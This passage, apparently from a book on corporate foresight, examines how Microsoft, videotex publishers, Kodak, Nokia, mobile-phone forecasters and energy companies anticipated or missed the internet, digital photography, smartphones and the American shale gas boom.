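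Microsoft was planning something similar. Its online service, the Microsoft Network, would come with Windows 95, and Microsoft would take a commission on what publishers and shops sold there. Employees who had seen the internet in use warned that this was a mistake, with no help from a foresight unit. In early 1994 a young programmer, James Allard, circulated a memo urging Microsoft to take the internet seriously. A few weeks later Steven Sinofsky, Bill Gates's technical assistant, got stuck at Cornell University in a snowstorm and noticed that students there were using the network for everything. Working directly for Gates probably helped him get his warning past what Ansoff called the power filter, which stops many messages from people without that access.

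On 26 May 1995 Gates sent his executives a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave". "Now I assign the Internet the highest level of importance," he wrote. He understood the mechanism well. More users attracted more content, which attracted more users. He also saw that online services would have to become places on the internet with something extra to offer, and that Netscape's web browser might make it less important which operating system a computer ran. (The memo is public because the government later used it as evidence against Microsoft in an antitrust case.)

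This forecast came late. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) collected 244 predictions about the internet published between 1993 and 1995 in *The New York Times*, *Wired* and other publications. The number of servers grew from 130 to 100,000 over the same period. By then, anyone who read a newspaper could have known that the internet was growing.

But Microsoft could still catch up. It had licensed another company's browser code, so it released Internet Explorer three months after the memo and had overtaken Netscape by the end of the decade, though courts later found some of its methods illegal. A warning in May 1995 was much less useful to a newspaper group with printing presses, delivery lorries and thousands of employees. Even Microsoft did not foresee that most of the money would come from search advertising and go to a company founded in 1998, Google.

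### What the scenarios of the 1990s covered

Hardly any corporate scenarios about the internet from the early and mid-1990s are public. Global Business Network, the consultancy that spread Shell's methods to other companies, kept most of its work for clients private. Its members have since told stories about warning clients, but these are subject to hindsight bias.

Shell published an outline of its 1995 scenarios. Both assumed that technology and freer trade would open up the world. In "Just Do It!", the winners were quick, self-reliant people who exploited new technology and informal networks, while in "Da Wo" they were people who invested patiently in relationships. The first is a fair description of the mood in Silicon Valley in 1999. But the choice between the two scenarios did not depend on who would control computer networks, which an oil company had little reason to consider.

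In *Future Scenarios for the Telecom Industry*, Shaw (1996) gave a ten-year outlook for the telephone industry and called forecasting its fate "dangerous conjecture". AT&T was already selling internet access by 1996, so a scenario that included the internet showed little foresight.

"4004 Futures for Teletext and Videotex in the U.S.," a 1979 paper by researchers at Baran's institute, is an earlier example of narrow framing. Teletext was a one-way relative of videotex. Judging by the title, the paper's futures did not include one in which both lost to something else.

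### Did planners miss the open architecture?

The usual explanation is that planners foresaw the demand but did not foresee the open architecture, which lets anyone join the network and offer services on it without an operator's permission.

Videotex and the internet differed most clearly in how people got paid. On Prestel, the British videotex service, a publisher rented space on the Post Office's computer and set a price for each page. The Post Office billed the reader and kept a share. On the internet, a publisher could connect a computer and start publishing. CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, gave the web software away in 1993. With no operator to collect payments and millions of sites competing for readers, publishers found it hard to charge for a page. People paid a small monthly subscription for access, and much of the profit went to companies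 that helped them find things, such as Google.

This explains why Knight-Ridder and AT&T earned so little from a market they had described correctly. Their plans depended on owning the place where customers met sellers. The same explanation also fits the failures in the Japanese surveys.

It does not explain why videotex failed in the 1980s, however. In 1990 only about 3.5% of American households had both a computer and a modem, so an open network would not have found many customers either. Viewtron failed because it was slow and expensive and needed a $600 terminal. America Online, which was as centrally run as Viewtron but cheaper and easier to use, had five million American subscribers by 1996.

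Central control also came back. Apple runs the shop where iPhone users get their software and takes up to 30% of many sales, an arrangement similar to Prestel's. The planners were partly right that an intermediary would take a share, but they wrongly expected it to be their own companies because they owned the wires or the news.

### Could anyone have known?

Planners can reasonably argue that nobody could have known which network would win. In 1990 the best evidence favoured central control. The French government had given away five million home terminals for Minitel, its state-run videotex service, while the whole internet connected about 300,000 computers. A scan of the press would have supported the same conclusion. Twenty-seven American newspapers published 1,066 articles that mentioned videotex between 1980 and 1992, and 493 that mentioned the internet or the research networks that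 preceded it.

The communications researcher Martin Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, argued that nobody could forecast demand for new network services. Most such services fail at first, yet most forecasts predict success, because a manager who wants money for a project will not tell the board that it has a 40% chance of success. Elton did not think Delphi panels solved the problem, since experts in a technology often have a stake in its growth. New infrastructure also attracts uses that nobody has discussed. Touch-tone telephones, for example, made automated telephone services possible, but these had not come up when telephone companies were replacing the dial.

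Some forecasts from the 1980s came close. In 1982 the Institute for the Future predicted that teletext and videotex would have "relatively widespread penetration" by 1998, and that people would use them for messages, shopping and finding information. According to the Pew Research Center, about a quarter of Americans were online in 1998. The Institute was right about the uses and the date, and roughly right about the scale, but wrong about the technology. A newspaper that had prepared for those uses without committing to videotex would have done well.

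The personal computer was another clue. *Information Technologies in the Home*, written when only about 15% of the better home computers came with a modem, saw a trend towards networked computers and expected more than half of the computers sold in 1988 to be able to communicate. That forecast was probably too optimistic, since only 15% of home computers had a modem in 1990. But it was right about the direction, which threatened companies selling terminals that worked with only one service.

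Elton noted in 1991 that videotex's designers had expected people to want information, but that communication between users had turned out to matter a great deal. Viewtron's managers had evidence of this in their usage figures five years earlier.

The defence is therefore convincing about which network would win, but planners needed only to treat that question as open. A scenario team in 1990 could have made one of its axes whether a single operator controlled the network or anyone could join. It would have had a good signpost in January 1992, when the engineer Mark Lottor published a count showing that the number of computers on the internet had roughly doubled in a year, to more than 700,000. This growth justified paying someone to monitor the internet, but not betting a company on it, because many small things double for a few years and then stop.

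Elton recommended building new networks gradually and using experience to decide whether to speed up or pull back. Videotex gave companies a chance to do this. Quantum Computer Services, a small company that renamed itself America Online in 1991, started an online service for owners of Commodore home computers in November 1985, four months before Viewtron closed. It had no special terminal to subsidise and could grow slowly.

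## Did camera and phone makers see digital photography and the smartphone coming?

Kodak and Nokia had better warning than the newspaper groups that tried videotex, because their own engineers built early versions of the products that later ruined the companies. The common claim that Kodak failed to notice digital photography is mostly wrong, and the usual account of Nokia is too simple.

### Kodak's ten-year warning

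In 1975 Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer at Kodak, finished the first portable digital camera, whose pictures had only 10,000 pixels. In a technical report the next year, he described a future camera that would be small, store colour pictures on removable memory and send them over ordinary communication lines. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) quote the report in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*. They add that by 1978 Kodak's managers were forecasting that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, though they don't name the document this forecast comes from.

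Kodak also did something close to horizon scanning. In 1972 it set up a division called Eastman Technologies to buy companies with promising imaging technologies, according to the 2023 version of Vinokurova's draft. The same year it bought Spin Physics, which made recording heads for video equipment, because television studios were starting to replace film with magnetic tape.

The best-known warning came in 1981. That August, Sony demonstrated the Mavica, an electronic camera that stored still pictures on a small floppy disk. Around then, one of Kodak's largest photofinishing customers asked whether it should worry about digital photography. Vince Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, investigated with the chief executive's support, as the consultant Chunka Mui recounts in *How Kodak Failed* (Forbes, 2012). Barabba's team projected how fast people would switch from film by comparing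 the two technologies on equipment cost, picture quality, and whether cameras, displays and printers would work together. They concluded that digital photography could replace Kodak's film business, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare.

The study does not seem to be public. Barabba described it in a 2011 book, thirty years later and just before Kodak went bankrupt, so his account may benefit from hindsight. But the 1978 forecast and what Kodak did next make it plausible.

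Barabba's team correctly identified the change, but whether it got the timing right depends on what "ten years" meant. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reports that digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until 2002. Ten years was therefore about a decade too early as a date for the end of film, but cautious and useful as an estimate of how long film was safe. In 1991, when the ten years ran out, Kodak launched a digital camera for professionals at $20,000 or more, and it had sold 974 of them by the end of 1994.

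Many outsiders expected the change sooner. Larish later noted in *Electronic Imaging In Consumer Photography* that Sony's Mavica had led many people to predict the end of film, yet consumers had still not adopted electronic cameras. Sony took six years to bring the Mavica to the American market, at $4,000 instead of the $660 it had first estimated.

### What Kodak did with the warning

The historical record doesn't fit well with Mui's verdict that Kodak did little with its ten years. Fortune's *Embattled Kodak Enters the Electronic Age* reported at the time that by 1983 Kodak was planning to put three of every four dollars for new research projects into electronics, and was hiring ten electrical engineers for each new chemical engineer. In 1986 Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1994 it designed and made one of the first popular digital cameras, which Apple sold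 under its own name. In 2004 and 2005 Kodak sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company.

*The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016) also rejects the idea that managers failed to see the shift to digital. Willy Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, so he has a reputation to protect, as do many of the former Kodak people whom Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed. Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, commented on Shih's article that the trouble was in the years before Shih arrived. A history thesis, *Missed Moments* (2019), also argues that Kodak missed its chance to develop the digital camera.

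Vinokurova and Kapoor's own evidence gives these critics some support. When Sasson's supervisor asked in the late 1970s whether work on the digital camera should continue, the head of the division answered, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Kodak also developed an electronic still camera in the 1980s but never sold it, although it sold players and transmitters for such cameras.

Kodak's main strategy was to combine film and digital technology. A Kodak vice president told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the highest quality required film as the input, with electronics between input and output, while Canon was already aiming for fully digital systems. In 1992 Kodak launched the Photo CD, a disc that held scans of a customer's film pictures at about 18 million pixels each.

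In the early 1980s this was sensible. About 80% of the film cameras in use cost less than $50, and matching their pictures would have taken more than two million pixels, while Sony's prototype had 279,300. But Kodak's managers compared digital cameras with the best that 35 mm film could do. Most families wanted good-enough pictures, and they turned out to care a lot about seeing them at once and sending them to people.

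Kodak's managers also wrongly expected customers to print their pictures, as did nearly everyone else in the industry. In 1997 Polaroid's chief executive said that "without hard copy we're in deep trouble. And so is Kodak." Kodak launched its own line of inkjet printers in 2007, the year of the first iPhone. Smartphones then replaced most digital cameras and gave people a way to share pictures without printing them. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

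Kodak foresaw digital photography but not the smartphone. Although Sasson's 1976 report mentioned sending pictures over communication lines, nobody seems to have forecast a camera inside a telephone with a screen good enough to replace the print.

### Nokia's early smartphones

Nokia was also early to the smartphone. In 1996 it launched the Communicator, a phone with a keyboard that could send e-mail and open web pages. Around 2000 its executives predicted that more phones than personal computers would be connected to the internet within about three years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that a Nokia team had also shown, around 2000, a design for a phone with a colour touch screen above a single button, which could find a restaurant and order lipstick.

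In 2003 Nokia announced a touch-screen phone, the 7700, but cancelled it before release. *Sidetalking* (2025) describes how users would have had to hold it sideways against their heads to make a call.

Nokia, like others in the industry, expected people to start using the internet on their phones sooner than they did. In 2001 the whole industry was waiting for demand for mobile data to take off, according to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*, a look back at that year's news. One analyst said applications, phones and networks were too limited for most consumers. He expected Bluetooth, which connects devices a few metres apart, to drive adoption.

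By 2007 Nokia was making about half of the world's smartphones. That year Apple launched the iPhone, which could not use the faster 3G networks. The iPhone mattered anyway, according to *Waarom Nokia stuk ging op smartphones*, Boom Management's Dutch summary of research on Nokia, because for the first time phones differed mainly in their software rather than their wireless technology, where Nokia was strongest.

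Nokia also saw part of this coming. In 1998 it founded Symbian, which made an operating system for phones, with Ericsson, Motorola and the British computer maker Psion. They did so largely because they feared that Microsoft would control the software on phones as it did on personal computers. They were right that a software company might take over their industry, but it was Google rather than Microsoft. Google's Android, which phone makers could use free of charge, came to play the role on phones that Windows played on personal computers.

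### Fear, software or too much agility

Nokia's share of smartphone sales fell from about half in 2007 to about 3% in 2013. Vinokurova and Kapoor count more than 80 articles and books on this decline, and those works disagree with one another.

The most cited explanation comes from Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*. They interviewed 76 managers, engineers and outside experts about events at Nokia between 2005 and 2010. They found that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pressed middle managers for faster results without explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers feared their bosses and each other, so they held back bad news about the software. Top managers therefore overestimated Nokia's technology and neglected long-term development.

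Ansoff's power filter describes powerful people blocking a warning they dislike. At Nokia, by this account, the people who had the warning withheld it. Top managers were already worried about Apple, so they would have learned little from a better horizon scan, but they lacked accurate information about their own company.

Interviews about a defeat can be unreliable, though. People who lost their jobs or reputations may remember more fear than they felt, and blaming a frightening boss is easier than admitting to bad code. Fear is also common in large companies, including some that succeed. Huy and Vuori, in *The Lessons of Nokia*, acknowledge that others blame software or complacency, and claim only that emotions were a big part of the explanation.

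The software explanation starts with Symbian, an old operating system written for small devices with keys and very little memory. It was therefore hard to adapt to large touch screens and hard to write applications for. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and more applications attracted more users, who attracted more developers. Ten months later Nokia opened its own store, which served many different phone models. In February 2011 Nokia's new chief executive, Stephen Elop, told employees, "The battle of devices has now become a war of ecosystems."

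This explanation covers more of the evidence, because BlackBerry, Palm, Motorola and Microsoft's Windows Mobile all lost most of their market share in the same few years, and fear among Nokia's middle managers can't explain those losses. It may still explain why Nokia took until 2011 to give up on Symbian.

In a 2021 article, *The curse of agility*, the business historian Juha-Antti Lamberg and his colleagues proposed that Nokia was too agile, which is almost the opposite of paralysis. Nokia did change course often, reorganising repeatedly and, by 2010, developing a second smartphone system, MeeGo, alongside Symbian. One company's history cannot settle whether it had too much fear or too much agility, and it may have had both.

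Nokia also considered Android. Elop later said he had turned it down because one manufacturer might come to dominate it, as Samsung then did. He chose Microsoft's Windows Phone instead, which proved to be a worse choice because few people bought it.

### The forecasts that companies bought

Companies could buy forecasts from market analysts, the best known of which was Gartner, the firm behind the hype cycle. In October 2009 Gartner predicted that Android would rise from 1.6% of smartphones to 14.5% by the end of 2012 (The Register, *Android to overtake iPhone in 2012*). It expected Symbian to fall from about half of the market to 39% but stay in first place (*Android to grab No. 2 spot by 2012, says Gartner*, 2009).

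A year later, Gartner (2010) noted that Android was about to reach second place almost two years earlier than it had predicted, but still expected Symbian to be first in 2014. Its rival Informa expected Android phones to outsell Symbian phones by 2012 (The Fonecast) and half a billion Android phones to be in use by 2015 (Fortune). In April 2011, Gartner raised its forecast for Android's 2012 market share to almost half (IT Pro, *Android to dominate smartphone market by 2012*).

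The shares in the table are shares of smartphone sales. The outcomes are approximate and come mostly from Gartner's own later counts.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Gartner | Android 14.5% at the end of 2012 | 70% |
| October 2009 | Gartner | Symbian 39% in 2012 | 4% |
| September 2010 | Informa | Android outsells Symbian as early as 2012 | It did so by early 2011 |
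| September 2010 | Informa | 500 million Android phones in use by 2015 | More than 1 billion by mid-2014 |
| September 2010 | Gartner | Symbian 30% in 2014, just ahead of Android | Symbian under 1%, Android 81% |
| March 2011 | IDC | Windows Phone 21% in 2015 | 2% |
| April 2011 | Gartner | Android 49% in 2012 | 66% |
| April 2011 | Gartner | Windows Phone 19.5% in 2015 | 2% |

In October 2009, when Android ran on less than 2% of smartphones, Gartner correctly predicted that it would overtake the iPhone and BlackBerry. But Gartner foresaw only about a fifth of Android's gain in market share and about a quarter of Symbian's loss. A Nokia manager who relied on the forecast would have expected three years of gentle decline.

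The analysts mostly assumed that market shares change gradually. That assumption usually works, but it fails when each new user makes a product more attractive to the next one. Their two forecasts for Windows Phone had a different fault. Both came within weeks of Nokia's agreement with Microsoft and roughly assumed that Nokia's customers would follow the company to the new system, but customers who wanted a particular application had no reason to do so.

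The Symbian forecasts failed partly because of Nokia's own decision. In February 2011 Elop announced that Nokia would move to Windows Phone, which signaled to shops and developers that Symbian had no future, and sales collapsed. No analyst could have known in September 2010 that this would happen. But Android was already overtaking Symbian by the time of the announcement, so Gartner's forecast for 2014 would probably have failed anyway.

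### The story of the 900,000 mobile phones

The most famous bad forecast in this industry may not be real. In the usual version, the American telephone company AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in the early 1980s how many people would use mobile phones by 2000. McKinsey predicted about 900,000, and AT&T stayed out of the business.

Accounts of McKinsey's forecast differ on basic facts. In WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the forecast dates from 1980 and covers US subscribers, who numbered 109 million in 2000. In the newsletter *So What?*, it covers the whole world. *The Economist* printed the worldwide version in October 1999 without a document to support it. No copy of McKinsey's report seems to be public, so the story remains unverified.

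The part about AT&T's decision is also doubtful. When the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the legal settlement gave its local mobile licences to the new regional telephone companies, regardless of what a consultant had told the board. AT&T later paid about $11.5 billion for McCaw, the largest American mobile operator.

The American forecast, if McKinsey did make it, was wrong within a few years. The United States passed one million subscribers less than four years after the first commercial service opened in October 1983, according to RCR Wireless. By the end of 1999 it had 86 million, according to the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*.

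Better-documented forecasts from a decade later were also far too low. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) collected several that the trade press had published in 1991 and 1992. One consultancy expected 1.9 million Europeans to subscribe to the new digital GSM networks by 1995, but there were more than 7 million by the middle of that year. Three others expected between 11.5 million and 20 million mobile subscribers of all kinds in Europe by 2000, when Western Europe alone had more than 200 million.

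These forecasters knew about mobile phones but underestimated how many people would use them, mainly because they didn't expect handsets and calls to become so cheap. Such an error is dangerous for a company because a low forecast seems to justify waiting. A board that would enter a market of 200 million customers may leave it to others if it expects only 20 million.

### Why correct warnings go unused

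Better scanning would not have helped Nokia or Kodak much, because both saw the change coming. Nokia saw that phones would become internet devices but misjudged what makers would compete on. A scenario team might have helped if one axis of its scenarios had been whether customers would choose a phone for its hardware or for the applications it could run. Kodak's problem was harder, because it saw digital photography coming and could make good digital cameras but could not make much money from them.

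Film was a very profitable business. Kodak had almost 70% of the American market, and its gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) was also close to 70%, according to the University of Cambridge's *The rise and fall of Kodak's moment*. If a family bought ten rolls of film a year at $5 each, a 70% margin would leave film makers $35 of gross profit a year. If the family instead bought a $300 digital camera every four years, a 20% margin would leave $15 a year.

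Kodak would also have had to share the $15 with more competitors. Anyone could buy the main components of a digital camera or hire a contractor to build one, so dozens of companies entered the market. Kodak's gross profit would have averaged $24.50 per family with 70% of film sales, but only $3.75 with a quarter of camera sales, roughly its peak share in America. The prices and the camera margin are invented to illustrate how a company could lead in the new technology and still lose about 85% of its gross profit.

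A correct warning also tends to look wrong for years. Kodak lost money on digital photography until 2003, while film remained profitable. In 1992 the securities analyst Ty Govatos complained about Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he thought was costing $200 million to $400 million a year. If Kodak spent at that rate for all ten years, it put $2 billion to $4 billion into a market that barely existed. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, later admitted that Kodak had expected digital photography to arrive quickly and needed an interim strategy when it did not.

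Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that Kodak's managers foresaw digital photography but could not find a viable business. This may be too generous to the managers, because Fujifilm, Kodak's main rival in film, faced the same collapse, spent a similar share of its sales on research, and survived. It did so by using its chemical skills in other products, such as medicines, cosmetics and films for flat screens.

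Kodak had tried that too. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for the drug company Sterling, mostly with borrowed money. In 1994 it sold Sterling to pay down debt and concentrate on photography, shortly after spinning off its chemical subsidiary. In other words, it bet on photography again sixteen years after its own forecasters had given film until the 2000s. (The chemical subsidiary, Eastman Chemical, had sales of more than $9 billion in 2024.)

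A company that cannot profit from a change can also sell itself while it is still valuable. Fisher and his finance chief discussed a merger with Xerox, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and others in the mid-1990s, but found no buyer. Kodak also considered buying Apple, which was then in trouble, but decided against it because it expected the two cultures to clash.

*Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) examines how Nokia moved from phones to network equipment. According to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*, a new board took over in 2012 and got top managers to voice opinions they had kept to themselves. They could then discuss giving up phones altogether. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in April 2014 for more than $7 billion, and Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion fifteen months later.

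## Did energy companies see the shale boom coming?

In 2003 almost everyone who planned around American natural gas expected a shortage. Output from the old fields had stopped growing, new gas-fired power stations were opening, and companies were preparing to import gas by ship. Today the United States is the world's largest producer of natural gas and the largest exporter of liquefied gas. Most of the large oil companies had left American shale to smaller firms, whereas Kodak and Nokia had at least built early versions of the products that ruined them. Shale also had only a minor part in the published forecasts.

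### How gas comes out of shale

Shale is hardened mud. It often contains gas and oil, but its pores are so small and poorly connected that the gas and oil can hardly move. An ordinary well in shale therefore produces very little. In a conventional field, the gas has seeped into a more open rock, such as sandstone, and flows to a well by itself.

Drillers solve this problem by going down two or three kilometres and then turning the drill to run sideways inside the shale. In a layer 100 metres thick, a vertical well touches 100 metres of shale, while a horizontal one can touch 3,000. They line the well with steel pipe and cement, and punch small holes through the lining with explosive charges. Then they pump in water, sand and a few chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. This is hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. When the pumps stop, the sand holds the cracks open, some of the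 water flows back, and gas or oil follows it.

A shale well's output often falls by more than half in its first year, so companies have to keep drilling. That is expensive, but it means crews drill hundreds of similar wells close together and can try something slightly different each time.

### Mitchell Energy and the Barnett field

Mitchell Energy, a medium-sized Texas producer, was the first company to produce shale gas profitably on a large scale, which took it about sixteen years. According to World Oil's *Shale plays revolutionize U.S. production*, Mitchell discovered the Barnett field in 1982 with a vertical well fractured with nitrogen foam, but the well produced little gas. The company tried a large treatment with thick gel in 1986 and a horizontal well in 1991, which failed. In 1997 its engineers tried "slickwater", which is mostly water with a chemical that reduces friction. Slickwater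 cost less than gel and released more gas, and by 1998 the results had persuaded managers to use it across the field.

Mitchell's first profitable shale wells were vertical, though popular accounts often credit the company with combining fracking and horizontal drilling. World Oil calls Mitchell's two horizontal wells of 1998 technical successes and economic failures. Devon Energy, another independent producer, bought Mitchell in 2002 for more than $3 billion and made horizontal wells profitable over the next few years.

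Rising prices helped shale gas spread. Gas cost about $2 per million British thermal units in the late 1990s and nearly $9 in 2005. The number of horizontal wells in the Barnett rose from fewer than 400 in 2004 to more than 10,000 in 2010, and drillers took the method to Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania. Shale supplied 1.6% of American gas in 2000 and 23.1% in 2010 (Wang and Krupnick, 2013, *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States*). By 2023 it supplied almost 80%. Total gas output had fallen to about 18 trillion cubic feet in 2005 but was about 38 trillion in 2024.

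### What the forecasters expected

The industry set out its own view in *Balancing Natural Gas Policy* (2003), a report by the National Petroleum Council. The council is a body of energy executives and other experts that advises the US energy secretary, and more than 100 people worked on the supply side of the report. It has two scenarios to 2025. In "Reactive Path", the government kept encouraging gas use while restricting where companies could drill. In "Balanced Future", it opened more land to drilling and sped up permits. Gas production in the lower 48 states barely grew in either scenario.

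The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, expected slightly more production than the council did, but also even more imports. EIA's *Natural Gas Markets* compares the agency's 2004 projection with the council's. The table also includes some later EIA projections. All figures are in trillion cubic feet a year.

| Forecast | Quantity | Expected | Outcome |
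|---|---|---|---|
| Council 2003, Reactive Path | Net imports in 2025 | 6.3 | Net exports of about 4.5 in 2024 |
| Council 2003, Balanced Future | Net imports in 2025 | 5.8 | As above |
| EIA 2004 | Net imports in 2025 | 7.2 | As above |
| EIA 2005 | Net imports in 2025 | About 9 | As above |
| EIA 2004 | Shale gas in 2015 | About 1 | About 15 |
| EIA 2008 | Shale gas in 2030 | 2.2 | Output passed this in 2009 |
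| EIA 2013 | Shale gas in 2030 | 14.2 | Output passed this in 2015 |
| EIA 2018 | Shale gas in 2030 | 26.9 | Output passed this by 2022 |

Hardly anyone projected the shale boom even a year or two before it came. Companies produced about 1.3 trillion cubic feet of shale gas in 2007, so the EIA's 2008 projection implied growth of little more than 2% a year. Output grew by about 60% a year over the next three years. The International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of oil-importing countries, also expected little change. In 2008 it projected that total American gas output would shrink slightly between 2006 and 2030, but by 2018 output had grown by about two-thirds.

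The council had good reasons for its pessimism. In 2000 and 2001 companies doubled the number of rigs drilling for gas, but production in the lower 48 states rose by less than 5%. Without new drilling, output would have fallen by 25% to 30% a year. These figures made it look as if the country was running out of good places to drill.

It also estimated that those states held 216 to 234 trillion cubic feet of undiscovered unconventional gas, which includes gas from coal seams and dense sandstone as well as shale. By the end of 2023, companies had produced more than that from shale alone.

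The forecasters never promised accuracy. The council told readers to treat its results as indicators of trends, and the EIA describes its projections as what could happen under stated assumptions, including that laws stay the same. That assumption excuses part of the EIA's error on solar power, because Congress kept extending the tax credits. It is a weaker excuse for shale, where the main change was in what drillers could do.

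The average error for gas production makes the EIA's record on gas look much better than it was. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports that production projections missed by only 11.3% on average and that 39% of them were too high. But many of those projections were for only a few years ahead, or for years before the boom. The average error for net gas imports was 285%, which makes the record look worse than it was, because percentage errors become enormous when the true figure is close to zero.

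### Terminals for gas that never came

Companies spent substantial sums preparing for the expected shortage. Natural gas can be carried by ship once it is cooled to about −160°C, which turns it into a liquid with roughly one six-hundredth of the volume. An import terminal needs docks, insulated tanks and equipment to turn the liquid back into gas. The council projected that companies would build seven new terminals in North America by 2025 in its Reactive Path scenario and nine in its Balanced Future scenario.

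Developers built gas import terminals with little delay. By 2011 American terminals could receive more than 15 billion cubic feet a day, but only about 1 billion arrived. JPT's *Beyond Forecasting* (2014), an article by two Bain consultants, puts the avoidable spending on terminals at "billions of dollars" but gives no breakdown. The terminal that Cheniere Energy opened at Sabine Pass, Louisiana, in 2008 cost about $1.5 billion.

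The final loss was smaller than the empty terminals suggested. Cheniere already had docks, tanks and a pipeline connection at Sabine Pass, so it added plants to liquefy gas and began exporting from there in 2016. The owners of several other terminals did the same. The council had estimated that the whole import chain would need $90 billion to $115 billion, but much of this was for ships and for gas fields and liquefaction plants abroad, all of which could serve other customers.

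Some planned projects also never got far enough to lose much money. Both of the council's scenarios included a pipeline, costing around $20 billion, that would carry gas from Alaska starting in about 2013. It has yet to deliver any gas. The council had complained that permits took too long, but in this case the delay probably saved investors a lot of money.

### Shell's "hard truth"

In March 2008 Shell published two scenarios for world energy to 2050. In "Scramble", governments competed for fuel and put off climate policy. In "Blueprints", cities, companies and eventually governments worked together on efficiency and carbon prices. Shell (2008) introduced the scenarios with three "hard truths" that the world could no longer avoid, the second of which was "Supply will struggle to keep pace". Shell expected growth in the production of "easily accessible oil and gas" to fall behind growth in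 demand by 2015. The booklet mentioned shale only as a source of unconventional oil.

The phrase "hard truths" was already in use in the industry. The National Petroleum Council's *Liquefied Natural Gas (LNG)* (2007) was a working paper for a report called *Facing the Hard Truths about Energy*, which the council approved eight months before Shell's booklet appeared.

Shell's planners had been thinking about American gas in this way for some time. In July 2004, Cornelius, Romani and Van De Putte (2004) used American gas as a worked example in *Three decades of scenario planning in Shell*, written for a conference of energy economists. In their diagram, new power stations raised demand while the cheaper American reserves ran down, which pushed up prices. They also admitted that Shell did not fully use its scenarios for investment decisions.

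Shell's hard truth of 2008 may even have been literally correct, since shale gas is not easily accessible and Shell was writing about the whole world. In Scramble, the global coal industry also doubled in size between 2000 and 2025, which nearly happened. But a manager who prepared for both scenarios would have expected gas to stay scarce, and in the United States it became so cheap that power companies shut coal plants and burned gas instead.

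Three years later, in an update to the scenarios, Shell (2011) wrote that the supply picture for gas had "improved spectacularly in the past few years", and called the North American breakthrough one of the most important changes since 2008. It noted that liquefied gas meant for the United States was now going elsewhere. But it maintained that the drivers behind its scenarios "remain fully relevant", and it fitted the new gas into both. In Blueprints gas replaced coal, and in Scramble it weakened the case for efficiency.

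This was a prompt and fairly candid correction, though by 2011 shale was supplying more than a quarter of American gas and was hard to overlook. Even so, when Stephen Millett, a consultant who develops scenarios himself, reviewed the update in *Thinking long-term* (2011), he listed record oil prices, the recession and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as things the 2008 scenarios had missed, but not shale gas. He explained that Shell meant its two scenarios as extremes, with the real future somewhere between them, but the real future of American gas was outside both.

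### Buying in after the boom began

The large oil companies then entered shale through acquisitions. In December 2009 ExxonMobil agreed to pay about $41 billion, including debt, for XTO Energy, an independent that specialised in shale and similar rocks. At the time, ExxonMobil and its partners were still finishing Golden Pass, a Texas terminal built to import gas for an expected domestic shortage, even though shale was creating a glut. The terminal received its first cargo in October 2010.

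The average price of gas fell from almost $9 in 2008 to $2.75 in 2012, when ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that gas producers were "losing our shirts". At the end of 2020, ExxonMobil wrote down its assets by more than $19 billion, mostly for gas fields in North America.

In 2010 Shell paid $4.7 billion for East Resources, which held shale land in Pennsylvania. In 2013 it wrote off about $2 billion on North American shale, and its departing chief executive, Peter Voser, told the *Financial Times* that he regretted the size of the bet. Shell did better with oil. It paid $1.9 billion for land in the Permian Basin of west Texas in 2012 and sold its business there for $9.5 billion in 2021, although it had spent heavily on wells in between.

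By 2010 these companies had understood that shale gas was plentiful, but they seem to have thought less about how that would affect its price. When everyone finds more gas, the price falls and companies that own gas lose out. The clearest winners were firms that bought gas, such as chemical makers and power companies, and landowners who leased their land while drillers were still bidding for it. Even Chesapeake Energy, one of the pioneers of shale drilling, went bankrupt in 2020.

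The Bain consultants made a similar mistake in 2014, when the boom was already obvious. They offered eight scenarios for 2030, with gas costing between $4 and $12 in 2012 dollars. The average price was below $4, the bottom of their range, in every year from 2015 to 2025 except 2022, though it could still rise by 2030.

### Why almost everyone missed it

Shale gas was publicly known long before the boom. In 1980 the National Petroleum Council published a five-volume report on unconventional gas, including one volume on the Devonian shale of the eastern United States. The government began funding shale research in the 1970s, and from 1980 Congress gave producers of unconventional gas a tax credit. A research institute that the gas industry funded through a government-approved levy helped pay for George Mitchell's horizontal well in 1991. Golden and Wiseman (2014) argue that the usual story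 of Mitchell's persistence leaves out much of this support. Wang and Krupnick also credit private ownership of mineral rights, which let small companies lease land directly from farmers, and the high prices of the 2000s.

So the forecasters had named the change, which is the first of the five tests of anticipation, but they badly underestimated its scale. In 1993 the EIA wrote that unconventional gas might exist in very large quantities but that nobody knew how much there was or what it would cost to extract. That was a fair description, but the EIA still had to put numbers in its projections, and the numbers it used were small.

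Planners also had reason to doubt shale gas because twenty years of discussion had produced little of it. In 1982 Exxon had abandoned a huge project in Colorado to make oil by heating shale, a different process that many people had expected to transform the oil industry. An experienced planner in 2003 had heard similar promises before, much as newspaper executives had heard about electronic news before the web.

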